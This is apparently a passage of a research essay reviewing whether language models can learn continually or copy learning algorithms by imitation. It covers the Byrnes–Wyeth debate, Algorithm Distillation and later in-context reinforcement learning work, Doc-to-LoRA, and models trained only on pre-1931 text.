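The most direct reply is that the model can write, so it doesn't have to understand the textbook in one pass. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the lower layers can use conclusions from the top layers. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can make up to a million computations in sequence. It could work out what a matrix does, write an explanation in familiar terms, and use that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors. The model also keeps its internal results for the text it has already read. One of Byrnes's critics argued that these stored results can serve much the same purpose as updated weights.

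Byrnes answers that a note is only more text, which the model reads with the same weights as the textbook. The textbook presumably explains matrices already, and if the model can't understand that explanation in a single pass, he sees no reason why it should understand its own. He would expect the model to fail even if it also had the notebooks of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who developed much of the subject in the 19th century. In his view, a student's notes help her because her brain has changed since she began. If she could send them to her earlier self, she would still need weeks of study to understand them.

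This is the weakest part of his case. Writing removes the fixed limit on serial computation, so how much understanding a note can convey is an empirical question. It can't convey everything. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token holds at most 15.6 bits, so writing out a network of 30 million 16-bit weights would take about 31 million tokens. But a note can be useful without copying a network. The model can try several explanations, work through examples and keep whichever version helps it most, which isn't possible with a printed textbook.

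Models may not learn this skill from ordinary text. Byrnes's critic expected them to learn it through reinforcement learning that rewards notes that help the model later in the same task. The critic conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning teaches it inefficiently, but added that people took a long time with linear algebra too. Byrnes extends his objection to any training that ends with frozen weights, because the finished model still has to reproduce the effects of millions of updates.

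Another critic pointed out that the same argument could once have ruled out models that do eight hours of a programmer's work, which includes learning unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that this needn't involve learning. He said someone who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of nonstop reading, could do such tasks by recombining what she already knew. That may be right, but it makes his claim harder to test, because almost any success could count as recombination.

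The last reply is that the weights don't have to stay frozen. A model could work for some months with notes, and its developers could then train the next version on the best of what it did. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has updated its model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. Byrnes agrees that such a system could count as a continual learner. But the learning then comes from the code that collects the data and runs the updates, and nobody copied that code from a demonstrator. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could get useful new concepts into its own weights this way, though he leaves that for events to settle.

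For somebody building a seed AI, it matters more whether retraining works than whether it counts as imitation. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* is cautiously optimistic. Researchers long worried that training a network on a new task would destroy its earlier skills, but this happens much less in larger pretrained models. Models remain weakest at cumulative learning, in which learning one subject makes the next easier, as it does for a mathematician. The essay suggests that writing notes, retrieving them and training them into the weights may be enough, and that the obstacle so far has often been cost. It leaves open the possibility that AI systems may instead need several kinds of memory that work together across all timescales, as brains have.

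### Wyeth's reply

Wyeth agrees with Byrnes that reading and writing with fixed weights won't be enough. He leans weakly towards betting that a modest addition, such as occasionally training a model on its own reasoning, would be. He mainly objects to the inference that a system isn't imitating if it runs a learning algorithm. People learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too. If a system works out from the recordings how a person learns and then learns that way, it has acquired its method by imitation, even though it now has to run the method.

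In an earlier exchange, Byrnes proposed a test in which AlphaZero trains at chess up to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stops. A transformer is given records of AlphaZero at every stage, then frozen and asked to continue the improvement. Byrnes was certain that it couldn't reach 3500, a rating at which a player would be expected to score more than 99% against one rated 2500. Wyeth thought that a future imitator could, if it had access to a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed.

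Another participant described how a language model might do something similar in Go. It would write out a position with an estimated value for each of the 361 points, consider the 14 best moves and the 14 best replies to each, and use the resulting 196 positions to correct its estimates. It would then train on the corrected estimates. Byrnes did not object to this, because this training changes the weights.

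By March, the disagreement had narrowed. Wyeth conceded that an imitator would need to start with a powerful learning algorithm, and that it might have to update its weights as well as rely on its activations. Byrnes conceded that if programmers wrote a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings, imitation could in principle find the settings that match a given learner. A seed AI might therefore copy a better way of learning, but it would already need a learning algorithm of its own.

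### Algorithm Distillation

DeepMind had tried to copy a learning algorithm directly four years earlier. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and recorded everything from the first clumsy attempts to the finished policy. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records by minimising

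−Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where n counts the tasks, oₜ is what the agent currently observes, and hₜ₋₁ is the preceding history, with its actions and rewards. This is behavioural cloning, except that the history spans several attempts at the task. Because the recorded agent keeps getting better, the transformer can predict its next action accurately only by choosing slightly better than the agent did in the attempts it has just seen.

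| Task | What the agent has to find | Length of an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | the best of 10 options with unknown payoffs | 100 choices in all |
| Dark Room | an invisible goal in a 9-by-9 grid | 20 steps |
| Dark Key-to-Door | an invisible key, then an invisible door | 50 steps |
| Watermaze | a hidden platform in a 3D pool, from camera images | 50 steps |

The transformer improved from one episode to the next in all four tasks, even though its weights were frozen. Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 combinations of key and door, and the training records covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer still came close to the best possible score on mostly new combinations. A transformer trained only on experts' finished performances failed in most of the tasks because its training data contained no examples of searching.

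The copy learned faster than the original. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the records, so the transformer learned to make in one episode the progress that had taken its teacher ten. When they gave it records of a nearly random policy to start from, it also kept improving until it was close to optimal. It needed a context of two to four episodes to learn this well.

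However, the tasks within each group differ in little more than where the goal is. Critics have pointed out that a transformer could succeed in Dark Room by returning to wherever an earlier episode earned a reward, and wandering if none had. A transformer that had learned this rule would look as if it were learning by reinforcement, but the rule would only help it find fixed places.

The bandit test has the same weakness. In training, the good options nearly always had odd numbers, and in the test they had even ones. The transformer coped almost as well as the algorithm it had copied, a standard one called UCB, whose usual version picks the option with the highest value of

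m + c√(ln t / n)

Here m is the option's average payoff so far, n is how often the learner has tried it, t is the total number of tries, and c sets how much to favour little-tried options. With c = 1, an option that averaged 0.5 over 5 tries scores 1.40, while one that averaged 0.6 over 50 tries scores 0.88. So the transformer had learned more than a list of good options. But UCB needs only counts and averages, which a network can compute by a shortcut, so copying it is little evidence about whether a network can copy the training of a neural network.

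Byrnes compares such results to watching a friend take 20 attempts to find a monster's weak point in a video game, then beating it in two attempts yourself. You have learned how to beat the monster, but not necessarily how to learn. He suggests a test: stop the teacher well before it has finished improving and see whether the copy goes beyond anything in the records. Laskin and colleagues trained their teachers until the teachers stopped improving, by which point the teachers were slightly better than the copy.

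Algorithm Distillation shows that a network can copy a routine for searching and then using what it finds, and can apply that routine to new goals without changing its weights. This would be useful to a seed AI, but it falls well short of the open-ended learning that Byrnes has in mind.

### Later work on learning without weight changes

Researchers now call this *in-context reinforcement learning*, and much recent work deals with its limits. Four episodes of Dark Room take 80 steps, whereas a programmer's first month on a project would take many thousands. Laskin and colleagues named long episodes as their main limitation. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) still describes the original method as poor at tasks where distant events matter, and proposes a recurrent version that carries information forward from step to step.

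The records also determine what kind of learner the copy becomes. According to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, records from tasks that never change can teach a model to keep trusting whatever once worked. The winner of the social learning tournament, by contrast, discounted old information. The survey warns against simply removing bad episodes from the records, because some of them show the moment when an old solution stopped working. For example, a recording of a programmer discovering that a date library has changed may be more valuable than ten recordings of smooth repairs.

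Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that must also keep their total penalties for unsafe behavior, such as entering hazardous areas, within a limit. In earlier tests, a version of Algorithm Distillation adapted to this problem had often failed to adapt to new tasks. It rarely reached the goal in a navigation task, and its total reward stayed below zero when a simulated body had to move under a hidden speed limit. Kwon and colleagues redesigned the teacher so that it first searches, more boldly when it is further from the penalty limit, and hands over to an expert policy after the first reward or penalty. This comes close to deliberately building the critics' simple rule into the teacher. It is sensible engineering, but it gives people back part of the work of inventing a learning method.

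In the discussion of Byrnes's argument, a critic cited OmniRL, which trains on a wider variety of randomly generated tasks. According to the critic, it adapts to benchmark tasks quite unlike its training, though it handles only tasks with a fixed list of situations and actions and doesn't beat good agents trained for each task. OmniRL is better evidence of a general learning method than Dark Room is, but it still doesn't show a copy discovering strategies that its teacher couldn't.

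### Writing a document into the weights

A model could also learn by reading something once and storing the content in its weights. The usual method is *context distillation*, in which a model imitates itself. The model answers practice questions about a document with the text in its context, then trains to give the same answers without the text. This works, but each document needs a separate round of training.

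Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to predict the result of that training. Given a document c, this network H produces a small addition to the model's weights, of the low-rank kind used in the experiments on subliminal learning. Training minimises

D( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ₊H(c)(y | x) )

averaged over many documents, questions x and answers y. The loss is zero when the altered model answers exactly as the original would with the document in front of it. On 100 passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the results were:

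| Method | Score, relative to having the passage in view | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 87% | 0.09 seconds |
| Context distillation, 100 practice questions | 65% | 631 seconds |
| Context distillation on the test question itself | 99% | 9 seconds |

This is a partial counterexample to Byrnes's claim that the only practical way to get the result of many updates is to carry them out. The second network had learned by imitation to approximate the result in a single step. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary distillation with hundreds or thousands more questions would outperform it, but that would take far longer.

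This kind of learning is narrow, though. The training objective rewards the altered model for behaving as if it could see the document, so if the original model can't understand a linear algebra textbook when it reads one, the method would mostly store its misunderstanding. A system might do better by absorbing the book one chapter at a time, as a student does, and reading each chapter with weights already altered by the earlier ones. Charakorn and colleagues tested how well models answer questions about documents, but they didn't test whether understanding can build up in this way. When a commenter raised their method, Byrnes replied that it was clever but not the kind of learning he meant.

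### Models trained only on old text

Nobody seems to have run the linear algebra experiment. It requires training a model from scratch, because telling a current model to forget something isn't reliable, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out. The nearest substitutes are models trained only on text from before a certain date.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when nobody had built a programmable electronic computer. The team gave models trained on such old text a few working Python programs as examples, then asked them to write new ones, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. These models did far worse than models with the same design trained on the web, but they slowly improved as they got larger.

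Each of their correct programs was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions.

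The result fits Byrnes's prediction but supports it only weakly. The models saw a few examples and no textbook, and they were much weaker than current systems. Their training text also contained scanning errors, which cut what a model learns from a given amount of computing to about 30% of what it learns from clean text, or 70% after simple corrections. The web-trained models had already seen a great deal of Python, so the comparison mostly measures the value of having learned a subject in training, not how far a strong model could get without that training.

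Later knowledge also leaks into such models. Talkie could give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, probably from modern introductions to old books or from misdated files. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A model for the linear algebra experiment would need the same kind of test before anyone gave it a textbook.

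*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a different approach, in which a model trained on text from before 1900 was then trained with reinforcement learning to reason about observations that contradict the physics of the time, such as the photoelectric effect. The model scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation. Because this training changed the weights, its success isn't evidence against Byrnes's view. A useful experiment would take three copies of a model and a set of books on a subject new to it. The first copy would only read the books, the second would also write and revise notes, and the third would be trained on the books. If the second did as well as the third on problems that none of the books solve, Byrnes would be wrong about notes.

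### The evidence since March 2026

Byrnes supported his argument with observations about the models of the time. He wrote that they did best with concepts that were already common in their training data and became confused by unusual private codebases full of interlocking parts. Mathematicians seemed to agree that models hadn't come up with useful new concepts.

The remark about mathematics now needs qualifying. AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, have since solved dozens of open problems. A long new proof introduces definitions and intermediate results that appear nowhere in the training data, and its later steps depend on them. Current systems can therefore handle far more new, interconnected material without changing their weights than Byrnes's strongest statements suggest. But many of the new proofs apply known techniques in unexpected places, which he could still call recombination.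 None of them shows a model with fixed weights inventing a field as large as linear algebra and then working in it fluently.

Byrnes's criticism of in-context reinforcement learning has held up better. He said in the same discussion that, as far as he could tell, nobody had demonstrated the version that matters, in which the copy finds complicated strategies its teacher never showed it. As late as November, Kwon and colleagues were still trying to get the method to adapt reliably to hidden goals and speed limits.
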